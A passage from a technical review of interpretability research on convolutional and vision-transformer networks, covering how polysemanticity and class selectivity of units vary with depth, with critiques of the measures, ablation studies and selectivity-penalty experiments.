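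A unit can serve two classes and still be monosemantic if it responds to one visual feature that they share. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a ResNet-50 unit for a mop-like texture that the network uses for both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat. The class names alone wouldn't have shown that the unit responds to a single feature. A more extensively trained version of the network had a unit specific to the Komondor instead.

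All of these examples come from layers near the output. They show that polysemantic units exist there in several networks, but none of the three disentangling studies compares an early layer with a late one.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Comparing layers requires a score that a program can compute for every unit. SemanticLens has a simple one. It embeds a unit's top image patches with a network such as CLIP, splits them into two clusters and adds up the vectors in each to get $v_1$ and $v_2$. The score is

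$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

which is 0 if both clusters point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. In a user study, this score did better than one based on how much more alike the patches become once they are split. SemanticLens mostly serves to compare whole networks, and it finds that wider and more accurate ones tend to have more specialised, monosemantic units.

Gupta and Kumar (2025) compare layers in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a unit, embed them with CLIP and try to group them into two to five clusters. They then describe the result with three numbers.

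The first, $S$, measures how well the clusters separate. For one patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and $S$ is the average silhouette for the best number of clusters. The second number, $Q$, measures how well the clusters $l$ match the class labels $y$ of the images:

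$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y) + H(l)}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a set of labels, and $I$ is the information that the clusters and class labels share. $Q$ is 1 if each cluster is exactly one class and 0 if clusters and classes are independent. The third, $D$, measures how clearly CLIP can name the clusters. It is the gap between the match scores of a cluster's best and second-best texts, averaged over clusters. The texts come from 200 class names and 67 general concepts, each phrased six ways.

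Gupta and Kumar compare each number with 20 values from randomised data. They subtract the random mean, divide by the random standard deviation, and squeeze the result between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, so 0.5 means chance level. The Polysemanticity Index is the product

$$\text{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D$$

and a unit at chance on all three scores 0.125.

They applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using enlarged images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class dataset. The median unit in layer4, the last stage, scored higher than three quarters of the units in layer3, the stage before it. High-scoring units in layer3 tended to respond to textures such as fur or latticework, while those in layer4 tended to respond to dog faces, car wheels or birds' wings. The top patches of unit 1680 in layer4 split almost evenly between vertical, column-like structures and foliage. Unit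 1721, which responds to dog faces, scored lower because CLIP could not clearly distinguish its clusters by name.

### Why the Index may rise without more mixing

Comparing layer3 and layer4 covers only the second half of a four-stage network, so even a sound comparison could not show that polysemanticity emerges with depth, which is what Gupta and Kumar conclude. Their comparison also has problems in each of its three factors.

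The most basic concerns the random baseline for $S$, which Gupta and Kumar describe as a random rotation $R$ of the 50 embedded patches. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged:

$$(R z_i)\cdot(R z_j) = z_i^{T} R^{T} R\, z_j = z_i \cdot z_j$$

All distances between patches therefore stay the same, and so does the silhouette of every clustering. The rotated data should give the same $S$ as the real data, apart from small differences due to the clustering algorithm's random starting points, so $\hat S$ should be about 0.5 for every unit in both layers.

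The reported results are very different. $\hat S$ alone distinguished real units from the random baseline perfectly in layer4 (AUROC 1.000) and almost perfectly in layer3 (0.960). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real unit scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline unit. The computation presumably used a different baseline. Without knowing which, one can't say how much of the difference between the layers $\hat S$ explains.

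The second factor, $Q$, rewards units whose features coincide with classes. Take a late unit with 25 top patches of cauliflowers and 25 of digital clocks, in two clean clusters. $Q$ is 1, shuffled labels give values near 0, and $\hat Q$ is practically 1. Now take an earlier unit with 25 patches of fur and 25 of latticework, also in two clean clusters, but with every patch from a different class. With logarithms to base 2, the clusters have an entropy of 1, the class labels have an entropy of $\log_2 50 \approx 5.64$, and

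$$Q = \frac{2 \times 1}{5.64 + 1} \approx 0.30$$

Shuffling the cluster labels always gives exactly 0.30, because each class still occurs only once. $\hat Q$ is therefore 0.5, and the second unit gets half the Index of the first, though both respond to two unrelated features. Real units fall between these extremes, but those in layer4 should be closer to the first, since class selectivity rises towards the output.

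The same factor can also raise the score of a pure unit. The method always tries at least two clusters, so it may split the patches of a general dog unit by breed. Because the breeds are separate classes, $\hat Q$ would then be high.

$D$ should detect such cases, but it doesn't compare the clusters with each other. Two clusters that both match "dog" much better than any other text would each have a large gap. The choice of texts again favours late layers, because three quarters of the 267 concepts are class names. $D$ also depends heavily on the model that embeds the text. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed it for 200 units with another CLIP text encoder, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.21.

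The Index as a whole isn't very stable for single units either. Rankings based on 40 patches per unit correlated at about 0.42 with rankings based on 50. Averages over a thousand or more units can be reliable despite that much noise, so the difference between the layers is probably not due to chance. But averaging doesn't remove a bias towards class-like features.

In deeper layers, the patches may contain most or all of the image. Gupta and Kumar describe them as crops as wide as the layer's receptive field, which is already wider than the 224-pixel image by the end of layer3. CLIP would then group whole scenes, including things the unit doesn't respond to.

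Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters matter to the network by replacing the patch that activated a unit most with other patches, for ten high-scoring units in layer4. A patch from the same cluster raised the unit's activation by 0.15 relative to its typical range, while one from the unit's other cluster lowered it significantly, which they interpret as evidence that the clusters are real. The decrease is strange for a polysemantic unit, because the patches in the other cluster are also among the 50 that activate it most and should keep the response high. Perhaps the inserted patch clashed with its surroundings, or the clusters separate something other than two features that the unit responds to independently.

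A unit with a low Index can still be polysemantic. The Index multiplies three factors, so a polysemantic unit can score low if its features lack names or cut across classes. Gupta and Kumar also acknowledge that the top 50 patches can miss a feature that a unit responds to only moderately.

### A different measure peaks one stage earlier

In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues examined all four stages of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Their measure rose until stage 3 and fell in stage 4, so it ranks the two ResNet-50 stages that Gupta and Kumar studied in the opposite order from their results.

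The measure is an entropy of words. For each unit, Yu and colleagues collect 15 image patches, cropped to the part that accounts for the unit's response. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, describes each patch in three words, with instructions to look for what the patches have in common. A second language model merges words with the same meaning. If $n_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs among the 45, and $P$ is the number of different words, the score is

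$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log (P + m)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{45 + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of dummy words, each with a count of 1, that bring the list up to at least 15. The sum includes them. A score near 1 means that no word dominates.

One unit in stage 4 of ResNet-152, whose patches mostly showed "blue", "shark" and "water", with a few of keypads and a burger, scored 0.81. Another, whose patches showed curtains, fabric, leaves and a skull, scored 0.95. On 300 random pairs of units, people's judgements of which unit was more polysemantic matched the score 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

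The dummy words and the three-word descriptions make the scale hard to interpret. If all 15 patches of a perfectly pure unit were described as "shark", "blue" and "water", there would be 12 dummies and three real words, each real word with a count of 15, and the score would be 0.70 rather than 0. A unit with eight patches described as "apple", "red" and "round" and seven as "pitch", "green" and "grass" would score 0.85. The stage averages all lie between roughly 0.82 and 0.87, a much narrower range than the gap between these two invented units.

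High scores can also come from features that are hard to put into words. Pospisil and colleagues' unit for upward-pointing tips responds to wolves' ears and church steeples. It would score low if GPT-4o named the shape, but close to 1 if GPT-4o listed the objects and their colours and materials, because nearly every word would be different. Middle layers probably have many such units, since their features are more complex than edges but often harder to name than objects. Yu and colleagues interpret the peak in stage 3 as a sign of more ambiguous concepts in intermediate layers, which is consistent with units that really mix features or with features that are hard to name. The 75% agreement with people is a single figure for all the pairs, so it doesn't show whether the measure works as well for middle units as for late ones.

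Layer width could also explain the drop in stage 4. That stage has 2,048 units, twice as many as stage 3, and SemanticLens associates wider networks with more specialised units. Neither study separates the effect of a layer's width from that of its position.

### What can be said about depth

The two trends in ResNet-50 need not contradict each other. The Polysemanticity Index is high when a unit's top patches fall into a few distinct groups with names and class labels. The entropy of words is high when the patches vary in many ways, whether or not they form groups. The top patches of stage 3 units could be more varied, while those of stage 4 units separate more clearly into groups such as clocks and cauliflowers. Both results would then be correct, but neither would show which stage has more units with unrelated features.

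We can be confident that late layers contain polysemantic units, because the evidence comes from several networks and includes tests of which inputs make a unit respond. The features mixed in late units are plausibly easier to name than those mixed in earlier ones, given the general shift towards objects, and the Index results fit this. There is no good evidence that the share of polysemantic units rises steadily towards the output. Of the results discussed here, only Yu and colleagues' cover all the stages of a convolutional classifier, and they don't show a steady rise. Gorton's hidden curve detectors are a reason not to assume that the earliest layers are free of mixing.

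In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues address two weaknesses of the earlier measures. Their method chooses the number of clusters for each unit instead of forcing a split into two, and it works for both convolutional networks and transformers. The abstract mentions a comparison across depths and architectures but doesn't give the direction of any difference.

### A vision transformer as a contrast

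In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) scored four layers of DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, using photographs of birds, and found the highest scores before the final layer. They also scored the raw activations.

The first score measures monosemanticity and is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The second is an automated version of the prediction task. A language model reads captions of image patches together with the feature's activations, writes an explanation of the feature, and then predicts its activations for new patches from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

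| DINO layer | Monosemanticity, autoencoder | Prediction, autoencoder | Monosemanticity, raw | Prediction, raw | Raw units with a valid prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0605 | 0.299 | 0.0610 | 0.297 | 19 of 200 |
| 5 | 0.0552 | 0.397 | 0.0609 | 0.277 | 33 of 200 |
| 8 | 0.0447 | 0.297 | 0.0612 | 0.238 | 73 of 200 |
| Final | 0.0500 | 0.349 | 0.0602 | 0.276 | 198 of 200 |

With the autoencoder, layer 5 does better than the final layer on both scores and layer 8 does worse, so the scores don't simply fall with depth. Monosemanticity hardly changes with depth for the raw activations, which are closer to the single units of a convolutional layer. The prediction scores for the early raw layers come from few units, because in most cases the actual and predicted activations were all zero and no correlation could be calculated.

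The monosemanticity score has a further problem. For a feature with activations $a_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and image similarities $S_{ij}$, Chiaburu and colleagues compute

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} a_i\, a_j\, S_{ij}$$

The score favours features that respond to every image, because it divides the weighted sum of similarities by the number of image pairs rather than by the total weight $\sum a_i a_j$. A feature that is fully active on 1% of the images, all nearly identical, scores about $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. A feature that is half active on every image, with an average similarity of 0.3, scores 0.075.

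On the final layer, autoencoders whose features were active more often scored higher. The type whose features were active about 50% of the time scored 0.050, one at 20% scored 0.022, and one at 0.8% scored 0.009. Differences in score between layers could also come from how often their features are active, so this score is weak evidence that early features are purer.

Chiaburu and colleagues connect the lower scores in the final layer with neural collapse, in which a classifier's late activations for images of the same class converge. That explanation would fit a network trained on class labels better than it fits DINO. The prediction scores don't depend on the faulty weighting, and with the autoencoder they are higher for layer 5 than for the final layer. But they measure how well a language model can explain the autoencoder's features, which may be quite different from how mixed the layer's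 own units are.

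## Removing, suppressing and transferring features at different depths

The ski-resort experiment on VGG-16 showed that a classifier can depend on a few specialised units, but it tested only the last convolutional layer. Other researchers have intervened at several depths by copying layers to a new task, switching units off, or penalising class selectivity during training. Broadly, early layers are useful for many tasks and need little class selectivity, while the layers closest to the output rely on it.

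### Copying layers to a new task

A layer whose features suit only the task it was trained for should be of little use for another. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this on a network much like AlexNet, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained one network on each half. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, randomly initialised the layers above and trained those on B. If the resulting network, called AnB, classifies B as well as network B does, the copied layers are general, at least for these two tasks.

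Freezing layers can do harm even when the task stays the same. To measure this, Yosinski and colleagues also built BnB networks, which keep the first $n$ layers of network B and relearn the rest on B. These did worse than the original when the frozen part ended at layers 3 to 6, especially at 4 and 5. The explanation they give is co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other while they train together, and the upper layers can't find the same arrangement again on their own. The total loss in accuracy therefore has two parts:

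$$\text{acc}(B) - \text{acc}(AnB) = \underbrace{\text{acc}(B) - \text{acc}(BnB)}_{\text{broken co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(BnB) - \text{acc}(AnB)}_{\text{specificity to A}}$$

This split assumes that freezing costs as much on a new task as on the old one.

| Last frozen layer | Loss on the same task | Loss on the new task | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | almost none | |
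| 3 | some | slight | broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | largest | clear | broken co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | almost none | clear, about 8 points by layer 7 | specificity |

Network B itself had an accuracy of 62.5%. Layers 6 and 7 are fully connected, so specificity was the main problem only after the convolutional layers. This fits Gale and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's mean class selectivity index jumped between conv5 and fc6.

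However, the random halves are very similar. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half contains six or seven of them on average, and a cat detector learned on A is useful on B. When Yosinski and colleagues put 551 man-made classes in one half and 449 natural ones in the other, the accuracy loss by layer 7 grew from 8 to 25 points. How general a late layer is depends heavily on the second task.

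Even the features from the dissimilar half were better than random ones. With random filters, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third on. However, the network with three random layers failed to converge in training, so other settings might have worked better.

Late features were also useful as a starting point. When the copied layers were trained further on B, the networks were 1.6 points more accurate on average than those trained on B alone, and 2.1 points more accurate if at least five layers came from A. Networks that started from their own layers and trained equally long did not improve in the same way, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. A late layer can therefore be specific to one task and still contain much that is useful for another. The method tests whole layers, so it can't show whether a few units or most of them account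 for the specificity.

### Switching off selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues asked whether class-selective units matter more than others. They tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small images in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index, set the unit's response to zero at every position and measured the increase in loss on test images.

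In both convolutional networks, selectivity rose with depth, but removing a selective unit did no more damage than removing an unselective one. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was negative, at −0.428. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In all three networks, removing a unit did more damage in early layers than in late ones.

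Combining units from all layers can by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and the accuracy lost when a unit is removed, because early units have low selectivity and removing them reduces accuracy more. The results for separate layers are therefore more informative than the combined figure. Removing an early unit may have a larger effect partly because it makes up a larger share of its layer. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 64 units, while the last has 512.

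The test also puts selective units at a disadvantage. The invented on-off unit with an index of 0.95 was on for 1,039 of 50,000 images. Setting it to zero can't affect the network's answers for the other 98%, however useful the unit is for its own class. The choice of zero also matters, since Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean response did more damage.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but finds that it often seriously damages accuracy on some of them. Removing a unit selective for beds, for instance, made the network much worse at recognising bed-related classes. Such losses are easy to miss in the average, since overall accuracy drops by only 0.2 points if ten classes out of 1,000 each lose 20 points.

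Removing units one at a time can also miss a feature that several units share, because the remaining units compensate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed many units together. Neither kind of ablation can show whether a network needs to learn selective units, because a trained network already relies on the units it has.

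### Penalising selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by making selectivity part of what the network optimises. They averaged the index $SI_u$ over the $U_l$ units of each layer, then over the $L$ convolutional layers, and added the result to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

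Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Averaging within each layer first keeps the wide late layers from dominating the overall average. The output layer is excluded because its units have to be class-selective.

With $\alpha = -1$, a mean index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. This is a fairly mild penalty, since a network that guesses uniformly among the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet has a loss of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$.

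| Network and dataset | Mean index without penalty | Mean index with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.57% to 53.60%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
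| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

Each setting was repeated with 20 random starting points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. These networks thus learn more class selectivity than they need.

A network could satisfy the penalty without changing what its units distinguish, for example by adding a constant to all of a unit's responses, which lowers the unit's index. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, the share of a unit's top images that come from the most common class among them. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the images, so it can't affect precision. Precision also fell under the penalty, so a constant shift can't fully explain the penalty's effect.

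The network could also move selectivity from single units to combinations of units, much as rotating AlexNet's conv5 spread concepts over mixed units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the networks had not simply rotated their representations. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum stayed very similar at every penalty strength. The penalty may therefore have spread class selectivity over several units there without removing much of it.

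### Early and late layers under the penalty

When Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity in only the first three layers, ResNet18 became more accurate and ResNet20's accuracy changed little or not at all. When they penalised it in only the last three layers, ResNet18 gained less than half a percentage point, and only in a narrow range of penalties, while ResNet20 lost accuracy. They conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

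This is the most direct evidence on depth from the penalty experiments, but the same $\alpha$ may not reduce selectivity equally in early and late layers, and the last layers are more selective to begin with. A fairer comparison would lower the selectivity index by the same amount in both. The difference in ResNet20 is still what one would expect if the output layer needs some class-selective input.

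Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy wherever it was applied, even in the last three layers, where units are naturally selective.

### Noisy and deliberately altered images

Selectivity may have effects that accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't capture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested penalised networks on images with everyday defects such as noise and blur. The ResNet18's accuracy on degraded Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% without a penalty to 17% at $\alpha = -2$, and it improved on all 15 types of defect. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15. The results were similar when they controlled for the networks' different accuracies on clean images.

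Low-selectivity networks were, however, more vulnerable to adversarial alterations, which are small changes designed to mislead a particular network. Leavitt and Morcos link this vulnerability to the early layers, where activity varied along more independent directions in low-selectivity networks. Adversarial alterations also increased the number of such directions more than ordinary defects did. They propose that units in low-selectivity networks take part more consistently in the response to every image, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

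Low selectivity therefore has a drawback that isn't visible in ordinary accuracy. Low selectivity also seems to result partly from training for robustness to ordinary image defects. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with AugMix, a method that improves robustness by altering the training images, mean selectivity fell about as much as under a mild penalty of $\alpha = -0.1$ or $-0.2$.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

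If networks need so little class selectivity, it is not obvious why they learn it. To investigate this, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured the class selectivity index of every unit at the end of each block after each epoch.

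Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages during the first epoch, within about the first 2,000 of its 10,000 batches. Over the next three to five epochs it fell quickly in conv2_x, conv3_x and conv4_x but stayed high in conv5_x. The final averages were between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two stages, about 0.4 in conv4_x and about 0.7 in conv5_x. ResNet18 and ResNet34 ended with much the same values, although selectivity jumped early only in their last two stages.

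The steep rise in selectivity with depth in a trained ResNet-50 is thus partly due to a decline in the earlier stages. Selectivity also changes within stages, rising from block to block in conv4_x and conv5_x but falling in conv2_x. A study that sampled only one block per stage would miss these changes.

To find out what the selective units do, Ranadive and colleagues removed units from one stage at a time, starting with the most selective or in random order. In the trained network, random removal did more damage in the first three stages, but removing the most selective units did more damage in conv5_x. These results show a difference with depth more clearly than Morcos and colleagues' results for the late layers of ResNet-50, perhaps because removing many units overcomes the redundancy between them.

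They then repeated the removals at different points in training. In conv2_x and conv4_x, removing the most selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later, although removing random units always did more harm than removing selective ones. The trend was less clear in conv3_x. Random removal did about the same harm at every point, so the change was specific to selective units.

Ranadive and colleagues penalised class selectivity in only the first three stages, with $\alpha = -20$, and varied when the penalty began. When it applied from the start of training, the network learned markedly less well and did not catch up even over 60 epochs. When it began at epoch 5, accuracy was almost as high as without the penalty. Starting at epoch 1 was also harmless, so selectivity seemed to matter only in the first epoch. They conclude that the class-selective units in the early and middle stages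 are left over from a phase when the network needed them.

The penalty experiment better supports a weaker conclusion, because a penalty this large could disrupt the start of training whatever it penalises. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the loss of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes ($\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$). At $\alpha = -1$, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. A network penalised at $\alpha = -20$ for only the first four epochs recovered by epoch 20, so missing the early rise did no lasting damage.

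The penalty may also have mainly discouraged units from responding much more strongly to individual images, rather than to classes. Leavitt and Morcos computed the class selectivity index separately for each training batch. If Ranadive and colleagues did the same with their batches of 256 images, a typical batch contained about 226 of the 1,000 classes, so most class averages came from a single image. On Tiny ImageNet, with 4,096 images per batch and 200 classes, the class averages were far more meaningful because each came from about 20 images.

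Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers become selective because the network is at first close to linear, so all its layers learn crude class features together and later layers reuse those of earlier ones. They found that conv2_x and the later stages represented images very similarly during the first epochs and then diverged. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that the network is close to linear. A ResNet's shortcut connections pass each block's input onwards, which could make the stages similar even if the blocks are not linear.

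Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that ResNet-50 learns simple cues in its first epoch, and some of these cues may happen to identify a class. Penalising colour preferences or other simple features at the same point would show whether class selectivity has a special role.

### What cheap suppression means for the trend with depth

Ordinary training usually makes class selectivity rise from input to output, but that doesn't mean classification requires it. ResNet18 reached the same accuracy with a mean class selectivity index of 0.12 as with 0.35. Since two networks can perform equally well with quite different selectivity curves, the steepness of the curve is a poor guide to how well a network classifies or how much each layer contributes.

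This applies mostly to the early and middle layers. Three results suggest that some concentration of class information is useful near the output: the removal of selective units from ResNet-50, the penalty on ResNet20's last layers, and the class-selective directions that survived the penalty. The information need not be concentrated in single units, because the output layer can combine many units in a weighted sum.

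The result also doesn't extend to the other meanings of specialisation. The penalty puts little pressure on a unit that detects stripes, for instance, because its class selectivity is already low. A network with almost no class selectivity could still have many units that match concepts or whose responses people can predict. Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not hold for units selective for features rather than classes, and there is some evidence that they don't. Ukita (2018), whose work Leavitt and Morcos discuss, found that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation harmed accuracy more than removing units with a weak one.

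Early layers can therefore be specialised without being class-selective. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiments, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, and replacing them with random filters quickly reduced accuracy. Their features are important because many classes can use them.

### Contributions instead of responses

A unit can respond strongly to an image without affecting the answer, or it can lower the score of the winning class. Melander and colleagues distinguish these cases with their contribution method, which they used to find small groups of channels behind ResNet-50's decisions. In its simplest form, the method multiplies a unit's response by the derivative of the winning class's score with respect to that response, the same kind of product that Dreyer and colleagues' method uses.

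A unit that responds at 5 where the derivative is 0 contributes nothing, and one that responds at 2 where the derivative is −0.5 contributes −1. Multiplying the response by the derivative in this way gives noisy results, so Melander and colleagues mostly used Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative over ten steps between a baseline and the input. These contributions add up to the score. Summing them over all positions gives one value per channel.

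In early layers, channels that contributed strongly for the answer at some positions also tended to contribute strongly against it at others, but this link weakened with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that contributions of both signs are needed in early channels to cancel the strong correlations between neighbouring edges and textures. A simpler possibility is that an edge supports the answer when it belongs to the object and counts against it elsewhere, while a channel for dog faces mostly supports dogs wherever it responds. Under either explanation, late channels affect the answer more consistently, a kind of specialisation that an index of responses can't detect.

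The growing sparsity of contributions is harder to interpret because the layers also become wider. For a list $c$ of contributions from $n$ channels, sparsity is the Hoyer index:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|c\|_1 / \|c\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|c\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. If 16 channels share the work equally, $H$ is 0.80 in a layer of 256 channels and 0.93 in a layer of 2,048. ResNet-50 widens by exactly this much from conv2_x to conv5_x, so sparsity could rise even if the number of channels behind each decision stayed the same. Width doesn't explain why contributions were sparser than responses at every depth, since both come from the same channels.

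The groups found from contributions matched classes better than the groups found from responses, especially in intermediate layers. Response-based measures therefore partly miss some class-related organisation in the middle of the network. For the class "violin", groups in one intermediate layer picked out shiny wood and hands, and the same groups highlighted these features in images of other classes. Such features help to identify a class without being exclusive to it, so the units that detect them may well have low class selectivity.

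Removing the channels in such groups became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which Melander and colleagues suggest may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning. If they number the blocks from 0, this is the boundary between conv3_x and conv4_x, where the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024. Removing a fixed percentage of channels after the boundary therefore removes twice as many, so width as well as depth may have contributed to the jump.

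## Explanations from composition and from the classification objective

Networks learn more class selectivity than they need, so necessity doesn't explain why selectivity rises with depth. One explanation is composition, in which each unit combines the outputs of earlier units over a somewhat larger region of the image. Edges can make up an eye, and eyes and a snout can make up a dog's face. Complex features like the face can therefore appear only in late layers, after earlier layers have detected something like their parts.

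The other explanation is the classification objective. Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $w_c$ the output weights for class $c$, $p_c$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct class. The change in $h$ that would reduce the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (1-p_y)\,w_y - \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\, w_c$$

Training pulls the last hidden layer's activations towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of the other classes. Earlier layers receive this signal only through the later layers, so they can more easily represent features that many classes share. Class selectivity should therefore rise sharply near the output.

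| | Composition predicts | The objective predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features in late layers | they can remain | they fade unless they help to tell classes apart |
| Class selectivity | at most a gradual rise | a sharp rise near the output |
| Untrained networks | wide receptive fields, but no useful parts to combine | no rise in class selectivity |
| Training without labels | much the same sequence of features | a weaker rise near the output |
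| Training on other labels | similar early and middle layers | different late layers |

Both explanations can be true at once, and the useful question is how much of the trend each accounts for.

### Simple and complex features in ResNet-50

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how early in a network each feature of its last hidden layer becomes available. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and decomposed the activations of this layer into 10,000 directions, about five for every unit. For each direction, they took its value $z$ on each image and tried to predict it from the activations of earlier layers with a linear model. If $z$ has a variance of 1, their complexity score comes down to

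$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} R^2_\ell$$

where $R^2_\ell$ is the share of the variance of $z$ that the model explains from layer $\ell$. With ten layers, a feature that is 90% predictable from all of them scores 0.1. A feature that is unpredictable from the first nine and fully predictable from the tenth scores 0.9.

Fel and colleagues sorted the features into 150 clusters and inspected 30 of them. The simplest features included colours such as those of sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people had intermediate complexity scores, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex features included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

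Complex features appear late here by definition, because the score is high only when earlier layers don't provide the feature. The evidence for composition is that the features with high scores are mostly structured parts, while those with low scores are mostly colours and simple patterns. Curves are an odd exception, as they were among the complex features although InceptionV1 has units for curves in its early layers. One possible reason is that the score overestimates complexity when a layer doesn't make a feature as easy to read linearly as it could, a limitation Fel and colleagues acknowledge.

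The simple features reach the last hidden layer through ResNet's shortcut connections. Fel and colleagues traced them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images. For the 100 simplest features, the shortcut carried nearly all the information from the third block onwards. For the 100 most complex, the shortcut and the convolutions built up the information gradually. VGG-16 has no shortcuts, so it must recompute a colour feature in every layer to keep it.

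Colour features in the last hidden layer are consistent with both composition and the classification objective. At the end of training, simple features contributed more to the class scores on average than complex ones, so the objective favoured keeping them. Part of this difference may arise because the measure of importance gives higher scores to features that occur in many images, such as grass and sky.

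Composition also sets only the earliest layer at which a feature can appear. Over most of training, the most important 1% of features became simpler, meaning that they were available from earlier layers. However, Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features after each epoch, so simpler features may have replaced complex ones in the top 1%, rather than the same features moving to earlier layers.

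All these features are directions, and a direction may involve many units. When Fel and colleagues hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the layer's units, complex features lost more of their information than simple ones. They take this as a sign that complex features are concentrated in specific units. But a feature that can only be read from many units together would also lose information when most of them are hidden, so the result doesn't show that single units represent insect legs or whiskers.

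### Colour and shape together

If late units combine simpler features, colour and shape should become harder to separate with depth. Taylor and Xu (2021) tested this in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, using pictures of 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation. They used AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a recurrent network that imitates the primate visual system.

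For each object and layer, they correlated the activation patterns for every pair of colours. This gave a list of 66 correlations showing how similarly the layer represents each pair on that object. They then correlated the lists for different objects. If a layer represents colour independently of shape, red and orange, for example, are equally similar on a hat and on a necklace, and the correlation between the two objects' lists is 1. The correlation is lower if the layer combines colour with shape.

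In all five networks, the average correlation between objects was above .98 in the first layer and fell from the middle layers onwards. It also fell for plain silhouettes, which have no texture, and for coloured bars at 12 orientations, so the effect does not require familiar objects.

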